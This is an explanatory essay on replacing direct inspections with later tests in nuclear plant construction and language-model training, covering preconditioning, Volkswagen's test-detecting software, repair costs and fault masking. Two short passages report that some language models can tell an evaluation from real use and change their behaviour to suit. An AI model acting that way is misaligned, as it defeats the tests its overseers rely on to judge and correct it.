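# Replacing Inspection with Later Tests in Safety-Critical Engineering and AI Development

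## What it means to replace an inspection with a later test

Builders of complex systems sometimes skip inspecting a part, process or dataset because they expect a later test to reveal any fault in it. Engineers do this in power plants, and AI developers do it with their models' data and training.

A contractor welding together the cooling pipes of a power plant might leave grit, welding debris or a rag inside, which could later jam a valve. Instead of looking into every length of pipe before closing it, the contractor can flush the finished system with water, filter the outflow, and accept the system as clean once the filter stops collecting anything.

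Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing writing. Some of that writing may be false, harmful or garbled. The company could examine it before training, but instead it asks the finished model a long list of questions and, if the answers are good, concludes that the data was good enough.

The contractor and the company have both replaced an inspection with a later test. An *intermediate step* is any part, process, dataset or stage of work that feeds into a finished system (here, the pipework or the dataset). A *direct check* is an inspection or measurement of the intermediate step itself, at the time or place of the work. A *downstream test* is a test of a later assembly or the finished system, used to infer the quality of an earlier step. *Substitution* means omitting the direct check because one relies on the downstream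 test to reveal the same defects.

(The parallel is not perfect. Flushing, the engineers' name for driving fluid through installed pipes, carries dirt out as well as revealing it, so the test partly repairs what it finds. An evaluation leaves the model and its data as they were.)

### One property at a time

An inspection checks for a specific property, such as cleanliness, strength or the absence of bad data. Whether a later test can replace the inspection depends on that property, because a test that covers one property may be worthless for another.

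In a pressure test, for example, crews close off a section of cleaned pipe, fill it, raise the pressure (often to 150% of the design pressure) and watch for a slow fall that would indicate a leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 *Commissioning Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* state that the test is meant to verify that the welds resist the load, nothing leaks and no component has permanently deformed. They do not list cleanness, and a dirty pipe can hold pressure as well as a clean one. The guidelines advise crews to clean the pipe before the test because debris can damage the seats of the valves that close off the section.

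The same guidelines give the simpler example of a lamp whose switch is outside the room. Someone who finds the switch on, walks in and sees the lamp lit has learned little more than that the lamp has power. The current may come from another circuit. The switch may be stuck, or it may also control lamps elsewhere in the building. The bulb may be the wrong size and overload its supply. To check for these faults, the tester has to switch the lamp off and on again, measure the current each time and watch the other lights.

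Functional tests cannot check some properties, which the IAEA calls non-commissionable attributes. Its examples include fire barriers, seals on electrical conduits and earthquake restraints for pipes. A new plant's fire barriers, for instance, are not tested by setting fire to the plant. Some countries require a named person to make sure that such items are installed as designed, which amounts to a direct check.

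Some defects in training data are likewise easier to catch with a later test than others. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on an openly released language model, describes filtering the examples for one stage of the model's training. The filtering removed degenerate text such as endless repetition, harmful content, personal information, unnatural mixtures of languages, and questions that appear in the public tests used to score models. A test of the finished model would probably reveal a habit of endless repetition. It would do badly at detecting leaked test questions, because a model that has already seen the questions tends to score higher.

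### What substitution is not

A builder who does both the inspection and the later test has not replaced one with the other, though the difference is easy to miss from outside because the final test takes place either way. In the lamp example, before touching the switch, the tester asks the installers for evidence that they compared the wiring with the drawings. AI developers have a similar policy called defence-in-depth. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), they combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards to limit the harm when any one of them fails. When a builder does both checks, a defect has to get past both, so a mediocre later test is less dangerous than it would be as the only check.

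Inspecting only a sample also leaves most of the work unexamined, but the evidence is of a different kind. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued a procedure in April 2026 for inspecting piping at advanced reactors, under which the choice of components and the depth of inspection depend on their significance for risk and on the state of construction. An inspector who examines twenty welds out of a hundred is still looking at welds, and reasons from those twenty to the other eighty. Under substitution nobody looks at a weld, and the reasoning runs from the behaviour of the plant back to the welds. (Sampling has troubles of its own. A random draw allows an estimate of how many bad welds remain. Choosing by risk puts the inspector where a bad weld would do most harm, but gives no fair estimate for the rest.)

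A builder may instead control the process and rely on that control in place of examining the product. Engineers treat welding as a *special process*, meaning that no later inspection or test can fully verify the result. The American Nuclear Society's *NQA-1* (2026), a set of training slides on the main US standard for nuclear quality, therefore calls for controlled conditions, with qualified people, equipment and procedures. Builders can treat cleanness similarly. ANSI/ASME's *Cleaning of fluid systems and associated components for nuclear power plants* (1980) applies throughout manufacture, construction, repair and modification. A builder who keeps dirt out of a pipe from the start relies on evidence from before and during the work, whereas substituting a later test relies on evidence from after it.

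Projects mix these practices freely. A plant may control its welding, inspect a sample of the welds, and rely on the later flush to check that the pipes are clean inside. It has then replaced inspection with a later test only for cleanness.

### Why builders do it

Direct checks cost money, and the cost grows with the number of parts. The shipbuilder HII requires suppliers of parts for nuclear steam plants to deliver them with internal surfaces free of dirt, corrosion, oil, grease and foreign residue, and to enclose a cleanliness report. Every supplier needs someone to do that work and sign for it.

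*CM2* (2026), which trained a model to use software tools, started from 310,000 machine-written dialogues. Cheap filtering by fixed rules removed 30,000. The developers then used GPT-5, a large commercial model, to look for errors of meaning and reasoning. This expensive check removed another 250,000, leaving 30,000. If GPT-5 judged correctly, a team that skipped its check to save money would have kept most of the faulty dialogues.

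People cannot read all the text used to train a full language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need more than 60,000 years to finish. Programs can filter the text, but only for defects that someone has thought of and described.

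Schedule pressure also encourages replacing inspections with later tests. Nuclear plants take anywhere from under five years to over twenty to build, and the IAEA considers a short and predictable construction time critical to a project's financial success. Because the final tests will take place anyway, an inspection that seems to duplicate one of them looks like an obvious thing to cut. The saving is immediate, while any missed defect is discovered later, when the repair may come out of someone else's budget.

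Sometimes a builder has to rely on a later test because inspection is impossible. Once a crew has welded a pipe shut or poured concrete around it, they can no longer reach the inside. Similarly, a company that builds on another company's model often cannot see the training data, so it can only test the model's behaviour.

The most defensible reason for replacing an inspection with a later test is that function is what matters in the end. A plant's owner wants a clean pipe so that coolant will flow. A later test also covers whatever has happened since the last inspection, which is evidence of the part's condition on the day it was inspected. The IAEA notes that equipment can be damaged between the factory and the site, which is one reason a factory test does not always count towards final acceptance. It raises the same concern about prefabricated sections of a plant, some of which weigh about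 a thousand tonnes. Lifting a section into place may change it, so checks made before the lift may no longer hold.

Whether a later test is a sound replacement for an inspection depends mainly on whether the defect in question would change the test's result.

### Building and testing a nuclear plant

The nuclear industry distinguishes quality assurance from quality control, and the IAEA's *Quality Assurance and Quality Control in Nuclear Facilities and Activities* (2020) collects the usual definitions. Quality assurance provides confidence in advance that the work will meet its requirements, through measures such as clear procedures, trained people and suitable tools. Quality control verifies that the result meets them, by measuring, inspecting, testing, witnessing and sampling. Direct checks and downstream tests are both forms of quality control, so a project can replace one with the other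 and still truthfully report that it has quality control.

Planners can make sure a direct check happens while it is still possible by setting a *hold point*, a stage that work may not pass until someone has verified the previous step. A component's inspection and test plan lists its hold points. This document covers manufacture and assembly, and in some workshops it physically travels with the component.

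The order of work is roughly the same everywhere. Suppliers make and test equipment in their factories. Crews on site install it, clean the pipes and test them under pressure. Construction staff then walk through each system with the commissioning staff, list what is missing or wrong, and hand the system over to them to bring into operation. The commissioning staff test systems one by one, mostly cold, and then run the connected plant at its operating temperature and pressure. In these hot functional tests, the main pumps warm the coolant by driving it round a closed loop, without nuclear heat.

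Fuel is loaded next, once the operator and the regulator have authorised it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators' *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) puts the usual time for an outside review after the hot functional tests and one to two months before the first fuel is loaded.

In the start-up tests that follow, staff first test the loaded reactor before a chain reaction can sustain itself. They then bring it to criticality, the point at which the reaction sustains itself, and raise the power in stages to full output. Once fuel is loaded, the plant counts as a nuclear facility, with additional safety and licensing provisions. A defect that first appears in a start-up test is therefore likely to be much more trouble to repair than the same defect found in an open pipe.

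### Building and testing a language model

An AI developer begins by collecting text, much of it from the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how programs usually turn this raw material into plain text, remove duplicates so that the model does not memorise repeated passages, and use rules of thumb to discard poor documents. These filters are direct checks, but they let some bad text through and can throw out legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English. Since nearly every developer filters in some way, substitution in AI usually means that nobody has checked the data for some particular property, and rarely that nobody has checked it at all.

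The next stage is pretraining, in which the model picks up language and general knowledge by learning to predict the next token across the whole collection. A *training run* is the process that turns data, code and reward signals into a trained model. During the run, the developer saves *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained model that can be tested before the run ends. Many developers add a stage called mid-training. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), they give data quality more weight at this stage and include code, mathematics and very long documents.

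Further training shapes the model's behaviour, usually with worked examples first and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts at tasks. *CM2* used about 8,000 dialogues for the worked examples and another 8,000 for the reinforcement learning, where a second model marked each attempt against a checklist.

Developers next evaluate the finished model by giving it examination questions, programming tasks, harmful requests and long assignments, and scoring what it does. An *end-to-end evaluation* tests the behaviour of the complete system without examining its data or training, and is the AI counterpart of the plant's start-up tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, a complication that does not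 arise when testing pipes. After the evaluation, the developer serves the model to users and monitors its use for faults that the evaluation missed.

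## The argument for replacement and the conditions it needs

Someone who wants to drop an inspection usually has an argument like this in mind, whether or not anyone has written it down:

1. The later test will take place anyway.
2. If the intermediate step has a harmful defect, the test will fail.
3. If the test fails, the builder can find the defect and repair it at a tolerable cost, before it does harm.
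4. Therefore the builder can skip the inspection and keep the money.

The reasoning is sound if the premises are true. In practice, nobody can promise that a test will fail whenever there is a defect, so "will fail" has to become "will very probably fail". The *detection probability* is the chance that a test reveals a given defect if it is present. Most of the ways the argument goes wrong make this probability lower than the builder thinks.

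For the argument to work, six conditions have to hold:

- A harmful defect would change the test's result.
- The test conditions cover the conditions of service.
- Nothing relevant changes between the test and service.
- The test does not depend on the thing it is meant to check.
- The builder can still trace and repair a fault that the test reveals.
- The builder runs enough tests.

Later stages may hide a defect's effect, leaving the result unchanged (*masking*), and passing a test once is weak evidence against a fault that appears once in fifty runs. The conditions about service, change, independence and late repair are easier to overlook because a test can violate any of them and still look well run.

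### Equipment prepared for its test

Emergency pumps, valves and diesel generators in a nuclear plant may stand idle for months and then have to work immediately. Staff test them at intervals instead of taking each one apart to look for wear. The test can replace that inspection only if it resembles the emergency. US rules call for tests of a plant's electric power systems "under conditions as close to design as practical". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also expects staff to test equipment *as found*, meaning in the state it has reached since anyone last worked on it.

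Inspectors at several plants found that staff had worked on equipment just before testing it. Engineers call this preconditioning, and the NRC issued an information notice about it, *Preconditioning of plant structures, systems, and components before ASME code inservice testing* (1997). The NRC's *Maintenance* (1998), a guide for its inspectors, defines preconditioning as altering, manipulating or adjusting the physical condition of equipment before a required test.

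At one plant, staff lubricated the stems of four valves in the containment spray system, which sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident, and then timed how fast the valves moved. The test was meant to show how the valves would have moved before they were lubricated, but the times were accurate only for freshly lubricated valves. At another plant, the written procedure told technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate several circuit breakers before testing them "as found", meaning in their condition before any maintenance.

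Preconditioning can also happen when nobody has oiled or adjusted anything. In one case the NRC describes, a single switch opened two valves, A and B. Staff turned the switch and timed A, while B opened untimed. They then closed both valves, turned the switch again and timed B. B had therefore always moved just before its own test. If B had been sticking, the first movement could have freed it, and the timed test would then have missed the problem. The NRC cited the plant for a violation.

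The order of apparently unrelated tests can have the same effect. Before testing a diesel generator, staff may lubricate the engine and turn it over with compressed air to clear any water from the cylinders. If they next test the valves that admit the starting air, those valves have already operated once that day. The NRC attributes some of this to schedule pressure, because plants combine maintenance and testing to shorten shutdowns.

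The agency accepts some preparation before a test where protecting people or equipment outweighs the value of testing the equipment as found. Diesel engines made by Transamerica Delaval tended to collect water in their cylinders while standing idle, and starting an engine in that state could damage it. Staff could therefore clear the cylinders first for a limited number of starts a year, but still had to make some starts without clearing them. Staff may also vent gas from a pump just before its test if they establish that the amount of gas would not have impaired the pump. If there was too much gas, they have to evaluate the pump as it was before venting. Measuring the gas is a direct check that replaces the evidence venting destroys.

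For doubtful cases the NRC gives inspectors five questions. Does the practice ensure that the equipment will pass? Would it have failed otherwise? Does the practice bypass or mask the as-found condition? Do staff routinely do maintenance just before the test, and do they do it then only for convenience of scheduling? The question of whether the equipment would have failed is the important one, and usually the hardest to answer afterwards. (None of the NRC's examples involves equipment that passed after preparation and then failed in an emergency. They show plants losing evidence, and leave open how often the evidence would have been bad.)

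New nuclear plants have a milder version of the problem, and no procedure can remove it. Hot functional tests run without nuclear heat, so they cannot reveal a defect that appears only in a running reactor.

### Changes between the test and service

A passed test is evidence about the item as it was when tested. If a crew flushes a pipe and then cuts into it to fit a valve, the flush no longer shows that the pipe is clean. Similarly, if an AI developer evaluates a model and then trains it further, the evaluation results may no longer hold.

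Gradual change is harder to notice than a new cut in a pipe. The NRC wants plants to test equipment after maintenance, partly to record a baseline for later comparison, but it warns that such a test does not show that the equipment will keep working until the next test is due. A valve timed the day after its service is probably at its best. The regular test is meant to show how far the valve has declined by the end of the interval, so a plant that always services the valve first will keep getting good results without ever measuring the decline.

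Anything that could introduce a defect should happen before the test meant to catch it. If wear or corrosion can introduce the defect during service, another test is needed after service begins.

### An item that controls its own test

US regulators certified new cars partly on results that manufacturers submitted from exhaust tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place. The tests followed published patterns of speed, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns. The software ran the emission controls properly during the test and made them less effective on the road, according to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department. A later version also used the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests, because drivers don't steer on a dynamometer. About 590,000 cars in the United States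 were affected, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The laboratory measurements were correct, but the cars' own software controlled what they emitted during the test, so repeating it would have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they tested three vehicles on the road and two emitted nitrogen oxides at up to about 40 times the limit. The certification rules also included a kind of direct check, which required manufacturers to describe and justify every device that altered the emission controls, but Volkswagen did not disclose this software.

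A car can also pass because the test covers too few conditions. If its emission controls work badly in the cold and the laboratory is warm, testing in the cold as well would expose the fault. Adding conditions does much less against software that detects tests, because its designers can program it to detect the new test too. A test that the software cannot distinguish from ordinary use is more effective.

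Courts and regulators differ on what counts as a "defeat device". Under the US rules that Volkswagen broke, a device could count even if it did not sense the test, as long as it weakened the emission controls in normal driving under conditions that the official test did not substantially cover. In July 2026 a judge at London's High Court took a narrower view in a case about 20 sample vehicles from other manufacturers. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that she limited the term to devices meant to make the controls behave differently when they sense the test cycle, and that she rejected most of the main allegations. The claimants' lawyers were considering an appeal.

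A test can depend on the item being tested even when no deceit is involved. If a crew measures the flow through a pipe with a meter fitted in the same pipe, grit in the pipe may also foul the meter. Some language models can distinguish an evaluation from real use, although nobody set out to give them that ability. A weaker kind of dependence arises when people test their own work, since a misunderstanding that affected the work may also affect the test. Programmers seem unworried by this. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked 17 of them whether developers are unsuited to testing their own code, and the most common answer was strong disagreement.

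### What it costs to find a fault late

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but often gives little indication of where. If grit appears in the filter after a flush, it may have come from any of dozens of welds. An inspector who finds grit at a weld already knows which weld it is and probably who made it. Skipping the inspection also leaves no inspection record to narrow the search.

Once the builder has found the fault, they must pay to repair it, and engineers widely believe that this cost climbs steeply with delay. The best-known source is the software engineer Barry Boehm, who first described the effect in 1976 and set out data from several large companies in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His curve for large projects shows the repair cost rising about a hundredfold before the software is delivered.

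*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the cost of fixing an error in the requirements, the statement of what a system has to do, at different stages of a project. The estimates are for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If the fix costs 1 unit while engineers are still writing the requirements, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. A project that relies on later tests would expect to find the error during integration and testing. The width of the range for operation suggests that the average is a poor predictor of the cost of any particular error.

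The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. McConnell (2001) points out that design, code, test cases and documentation all depend on the requirements, so a mistake in the requirements spreads to them. He saw no sign in industry data that the pattern had changed.

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. The developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers calculated the cost per defect by dividing the time spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects found in it, so the figures include time spent searching for defects as well as fixing them.

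Mistakes made in coding took a median of 10 minutes to resolve in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing with users. The time for requirements mistakes rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 33 in integration testing, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Only the rise for planning mistakes was significant, with the time tripling from 8 minutes to 24.

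The researchers also traced where the belief had come from. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. Stecklein and colleagues had listed nine references as studies of the cost of errors, and only Boehm's book rested on real project data. Several of the others used made-up examples. (This counts against the list. Menzies and colleagues do include the NASA paper's own estimates among the nine sources they found that drew on real projects.)

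This is weaker support for skipping an inspection than it may appear. All 171 projects used the same development method, in which programmers review their own work and colleagues then inspect it. Teams had found and fixed 44% of their defects before coding began. The study therefore shows that the defects left for testing took little effort to fix in projects that had kept their direct checks. A project that dropped those checks would leave many more defects for its tests to catch, perhaps including the awkward ones that reviewers currently find.

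Most of the projects were also small, with a median length of about two months, and the data stop at delivery. Medians are also a limited measure, because a budget has to cover the average repair, and a few disastrous repairs can raise the average without changing the median. Menzies and colleagues also checked the 90th percentile and found at most a threefold rise, which makes frequent disasters unlikely but cannot rule out a one-in-a-thousand defect that delays the whole project. They claim only that the effect is not universal, and allow that it may still hold for very large systems.

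Delay is more likely to make a fault harder to fix in physical construction than in software. A programmer can correct every copy of a program by sending out an update, and Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook was sending out its whole 1.5-gigabyte program daily, in 30 minutes. A builder has to reach each faulty part, which may mean cutting a pipe or breaking concrete, then replace material and repeat any test that the repair has invalidated. Opening a system can also let in dirt. Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction between the basic design of an aircraft carrier, where an early mistake may be too expensive to correct, and smaller software projects such as its radar displays.

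Even a software fault is hard to fix when it is tied to hardware. The EPA issued its first notice to Volkswagen in September 2015. Regulators approved the first repair in January 2017 and were still approving others in July 2018. They rejected the repair the company proposed for an older manual Passat.

A trained language model falls partly on each side. It is as easy to copy as any other software, but the developer cannot delete a bad training document from it the way a programmer deletes a bad line of code, and may have to repeat some of the training.

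### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a contractor is deciding whether to inspect the inside of a pipe section before closing it. The section contains harmful debris with probability *p*, and the inspection costs *c*. Removing the debris costs *E* if the inspection finds it and *L* if a later test does. The test detects debris with probability *d*. If the test misses the debris and it jams a valve in service, the harm is *H*. For simplicity, assume that the inspection catches all debris and that the test takes place either way, so its cost doesn't affect the decision.

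With the inspection, the expected cost is *c* + *pE*. Without it, the expected cost is *p*[*dL* + (1 − *d*)*H*], because the test catches a fraction *d* of the defects late and misses the rest. Skipping the inspection therefore pays only if

*c* > *p*[*d*(*L* − *E*) + (1 − *d*)(*H* − *E*)].

The right side is the value of the inspection. The term with *L* is the extra cost of repairing late, and the term with *H* is the damage from defects that nobody catches.

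With *p* = 0.02, *c* = $2,000, *E* = $5,000, *L* = $100,000 and *H* = $10 million, the right side is $11,800 if the test catches 95% of defects, which is nearly six times the cost of the inspection. If the test catches 99.9%, the right side falls to about $2,100, still slightly more than the inspection costs. The contractor gains by skipping the inspection only if the test misses fewer than about one defect in 2,000.

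The dispute about late repair can be tested in the same way. The table gives the value of the inspection with the original figures, and again assuming that late repair costs no more than early repair.

| Detection probability | Late repair costs $100,000 | Late repair costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $11,800 | about $10,000 |
| 0.999 | about $2,100 | about $200 |

With the weaker test, the disagreement about the cost of delay hardly affects whether to keep the inspection, because most of the inspection's value comes from catching defects that the test would miss. The cost of delay becomes decisive when the test is stronger. An excellent test justifies dropping a $2,000 inspection for software that is quick to correct, but does not quite justify dropping it for the pipe.

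The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and *d* is the input most likely to be wrong. It has to be the probability that the test, as actually run, reveals this particular defect in an item that will go into service in the same state. Preconditioning lowers *d*, and the test results don't show the change. The official emissions test produced accurate measurements of Volkswagen's cars, but its probability of detecting their excess emissions was close to zero.

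Real inspections miss debris too. If this one catches only 80% of it, and the test is as good at catching what the inspector missed as it is at catching other debris, the inspection is worth 80% as much. With the 99.9% test, that is about $1,700, which is now less than the inspection costs. A poor inspection is therefore a fair reason to rely on a good test, and so is a low defect rate. With the 95% test, the contractor would do better to skip the inspection if fewer than about one section in 300 contained harmful debris.

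The value of the inspection also depends on who pays *H*. If the contractor would pay only $100,000 of the $10 million, and the plant's owner or the public would bear the rest, the inspection is worth $1,900 to the contractor even with the 95% test. A contractor who considered only the firm's own costs would skip it, which is one argument for letting a regulator or the customer decide.

Finally, the estimate of *p* usually comes from past inspections. A contractor who stops inspecting because defects have been rare no longer collects the data that would show whether they are still rare. Crews who know that nobody will look inside the pipe may also take less care to keep it clean.

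## Why a defect may not show in the final result

The contractor's calculation used a single number, *d*, for the chance that the flush reveals debris. Software researchers have studied what determines such a probability because, unlike engineers working on a pipe, they can plant a fault in a program, run it a million times and compare its intermediate values with the correct ones. Their results bear on the first of the six conditions for replacing an inspection, that a harmful defect would change the test's result.

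### From a fault to a failed test

In *PIE*, Voas (1992) described three things that have to happen before a fault in a program affects its output. The program has to execute the faulty section (execution). That section has to corrupt the values the program holds in memory at that moment (infection). The corrupted values then have to change the output (propagation).

Later researchers added a fourth step. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) describes it as recognising that the output is wrong. A person or a checking program has to compare the output with the right answer.

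The program below adapts an example from *Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011). Its second line should add 2 to x but multiplies x by 3 instead. The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so 7 % 4 is 3.

```
int f(int x, bool adjust) {
    if (adjust) x = 3 * x;    // should be x = x + 2
    if (x > 0)  x = x % 4;
    return x;
}
```

Four inputs take the fault different distances towards a failed test. The correct values are in brackets.

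| Input | x after the second line | Output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, adjust off | 4 (4) | 0 (0) | The program skips the fault |
| x = 1, adjust on | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | The fault executes but happens to give the right value |
| x = 5, adjust on | 15 (7) | 3 (3) | The state is wrong but the output is right |
| x = 4, adjust on | 12 (6) | 0 (2) | The output is wrong |

Only the last input can reveal the fault, and only if the tester knows the answer should be 2. A test that merely checked for an output between 0 and 3 would pass.

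With input 5, the fault is active but a later line hides its effect, which is an example of masking. With the adjustment on, the program gives the right output for every positive odd number and the wrong output for every positive even number. A tester who tried only 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would not find the fault.

The probability that a test detects a fault is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose half of all tests execute the faulty section, the fault corrupts the state in a fifth of those, and the error reaches the output in a tenth of those. If the tester always recognises a wrong output, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 per test. The chance that 100 independent tests all miss the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the tester recognises only half of the wrong outputs, that chance rises to about 61%.

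Now suppose the tester checks the state immediately after the faulty section. The error no longer has to reach the output, so each test has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of detecting the fault, and the chance that 100 tests all miss it falls to about 1 in 38,000. Somebody reading the code can find the fault without any of the steps happening, though readers overlook things too.

These figures depend on the tests being independent. Five tests with odd numbers are hardly better than one, because the same property of the input hides the fault each time.

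### Masking as lost information

The fault disappears at input 5 because taking a remainder turns many numbers into the same one. Both 7 and 15 become 3, and from then on nothing in the program distinguishes the correct run from the faulty one. Clark and Hierons call this a collision, and masking requires a collision between the correct state and the wrong state. If the later lines only added 10 to x, different values would stay different and no error could vanish.

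To measure how much a program merges its inputs, they use entropy, the standard measure of information. If a quantity *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

When all the values are equally likely, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a random whole number from 1 to 100 has 6.64. Clark and Hierons define the *squeeziness* of a program *f*, with inputs *I* and outputs *O*, as the entropy that it destroys:

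Sq(*f*) = *H*(*I*) − *H*(*O*).

The definition assumes a program that always gives the same output for the same input. If every input gives a different output, squeeziness is zero and masking is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 100, if equally likely, have 6.64 bits of entropy. Dividing them by 4 and keeping only the remainder leaves four equally likely outputs, which have 2 bits, so the squeeziness is 4.64 bits. Patel and colleagues give an example with a smaller loss, multiplying two dice. The 36 possible rolls have 5.17 bits and the 18 possible products have 4.04, so the squeeziness is 1.13 bits. Someone who sees only the product 12 can't tell whether the dice showed 2 and 6 or 3 and 4.

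An older measure, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs, does not account for how the inputs are distributed among the outputs. If six inputs lead to two outputs, the ratio is 3 whether the inputs split three and three or five and one. Squeeziness is 1.58 bits for the even split and 1.93 bits for the uneven one, where five of the six inputs cannot be distinguished by their output.

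Clark and Hierons compared both measures with the chance that two randomly chosen inputs collide. They simulated functions with between 100,000 and 100 million inputs. The correlation was above 0.96 for squeeziness, and between 0.58 and 0.89 for the ratio. (The relationship is statistical. They also constructed two tiny functions for which the one with lower squeeziness has the higher chance of a collision.)

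However, a real fault does not produce random wrong values. Two random numbers from 1 to 100 leave the same remainder after division by 4 about 24% of the time, while the fault in the example gives the right output for half of all positive inputs. The wrong value 3*x* and the right value *x* + 2 differ by 2*x* − 2, which is a multiple of 4 whenever *x* is odd. Squeeziness can therefore show where masking is likely, but the masking rate for a particular fault may be quite different.

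### How common masking is

In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014) ran 7,140,000 test cases on 30 actual programs. They found that masking, which researchers usually call "failed error propagation", affected one test in ten on average. They also tried five measures of the information lost between a chosen statement and the output, which differed in whether they covered only code that can run after the statement and whether they followed a single path. Two of the five had a rank correlation with masking close to 0.95.

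This is a strong result, but the researchers had complete information about both the masking and the entropy, which a working tester would not have. They present measures that are easier to obtain as a longer-term possibility. Patel and colleagues tried one such measure, the squeeziness of the whole program divided by the entropy of its inputs. *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, by Clark, Hierons and Patel, had shown that plain squeeziness does not put programs with different sets of inputs on one scale, and dividing by the entropy does. The rank correlation with masking was 0.77 across 18 C programs, each run on 5,000 random inputs. The programs totalled fewer than 700 lines and accepted only numbers. The faults were artificial, made by software that alters one statement at a time.

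Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, instead used 386 real faults from six open-source projects, all in a public collection that keeps the faulty and corrected versions of each program. They first tested the methods that contained the faults (methods are the small named units that make up a Java program). They used a test generator, with a target of 1,000 different runs through each fault, and compared the values inside the faulty and corrected versions as they ran.

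The researchers found no masking in 258,372 such runs. In 54% of them, the fault had an effect visible outside the method. In the other 46%, the program executed the faulty code, but the values inside the method were the same as in the corrected version. When the researchers planted 1,125 artificial faults in a sample of the same projects' methods, masking appeared in 3.7% of runs, so artificial faults may exaggerate how often a single method hides an error.

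Part of the reason is that in 35% of the faulty methods, the fix changed the line that returns the result or added a condition that returns or stops early. Such errors have little or no later code to hide them. Jahangirova and colleagues also suspect that the Java style of writing many short methods leaves less room for masking than long computations in other languages would.

They then tested a complete system, the Closure Compiler, which shrinks JavaScript programs. They ran it on several thousand files from popular projects and again compared the internal behavior and output of the faulty and corrected versions. This time an error counted as masked if it left the compiler's final output unchanged, which happened in 60 of the 528 runs that executed a fault (11.4%). In 8 runs, one of the faults was masked within its own method. The test generator had failed to produce tests for that method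 in the first experiment, so that experiment's result of zero slightly understates how often faults are masked within a method.

The 11.4% is a rough figure. All 60 masked runs came from 4 faults, and 41 of those runs came from one fault. The collection also contains only faults that somebody noticed and corrected, so faults that almost always stay hidden are probably missing.

In the compiler experiment, faulty code that never ran was much more common than masking. The files triggered only 22 of the 132 known faults, so the other 110 could not have shown in the output. A builder who worries about masking should first check whether the final test exercises the part at all.

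Earlier studies reported rates from 7.4% to 78%. The highest came from 12 real faults in a single C program of about 1,000 lines. The rates differ partly because researchers counted different things. *How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?* distinguishes a weak form, in which the fault executes without corrupting anything, from a strong form, in which the corruption fails to reach the output. The rate for the Java methods is 46% if both forms are counted and zero if only the strong form is.

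For deciding whether to drop an inspection, the difference between the results for methods and for the whole compiler is more useful than any single rate. When the test is close to the fault, checking the output seems to be nearly as good as checking the internal state. When a whole system lies between them, errors have more chances to disappear, and Jahangirova and colleagues advise testers to check intermediate results as well. They mention an earlier proposal by Voas and Keith Miller to put these checks where analysis suggests that errors tend to disappear, as a compromise between checking every line and checking none.

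Testers can also choose inputs that are more likely to carry an error through to the output. Clark and Hierons describe experiments on software that programmers had just changed. When testers picked tests only because they executed the changed lines, in all but one case fewer than 23% of the test sets revealed any change in behaviour. A method called MATRIX picks tests in which the difference is likely to spread to later steps. With MATRIX, over 90% of the test sets revealed the change in every version of one of the two programs. This makes the later test a better replacement for inspection, but the tester has to analyse the code to choose the inputs, which uses up some of the effort saved by not inspecting it.

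### Testing the whole and testing the parts

Even without masking, a good test of a whole system can be a poor test of one of its parts. In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) proposed axioms that any sensible rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough should satisfy. Some are hardly controversial, such as the axiom that adding tests to an adequate set cannot make it inadequate. Two others concern how testing a whole program relates to testing its parts.

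One axiom states that a set of tests can be adequate for a whole program without being adequate for a part of it. Suppose a program uses a square-root routine to calculate the side of a square field from its area. Areas are never negative, so even thorough tests of the program never give the routine a negative number. If the routine runs forever on negative numbers, nobody will learn this until a programmer uses the routine in another program.

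The other axiom is that tests can be adequate for each part without being adequate for the whole. For example, a program might have two stages, where the first can follow route A or B and the second can follow C or D. If one test takes A then C, and another takes B then D, together they exercise every route in each stage, but they never try A followed by D or B followed by C. They will miss a fault that occurs only in one of those combinations. This is a reason to keep the final test even when every part has passed inspection.

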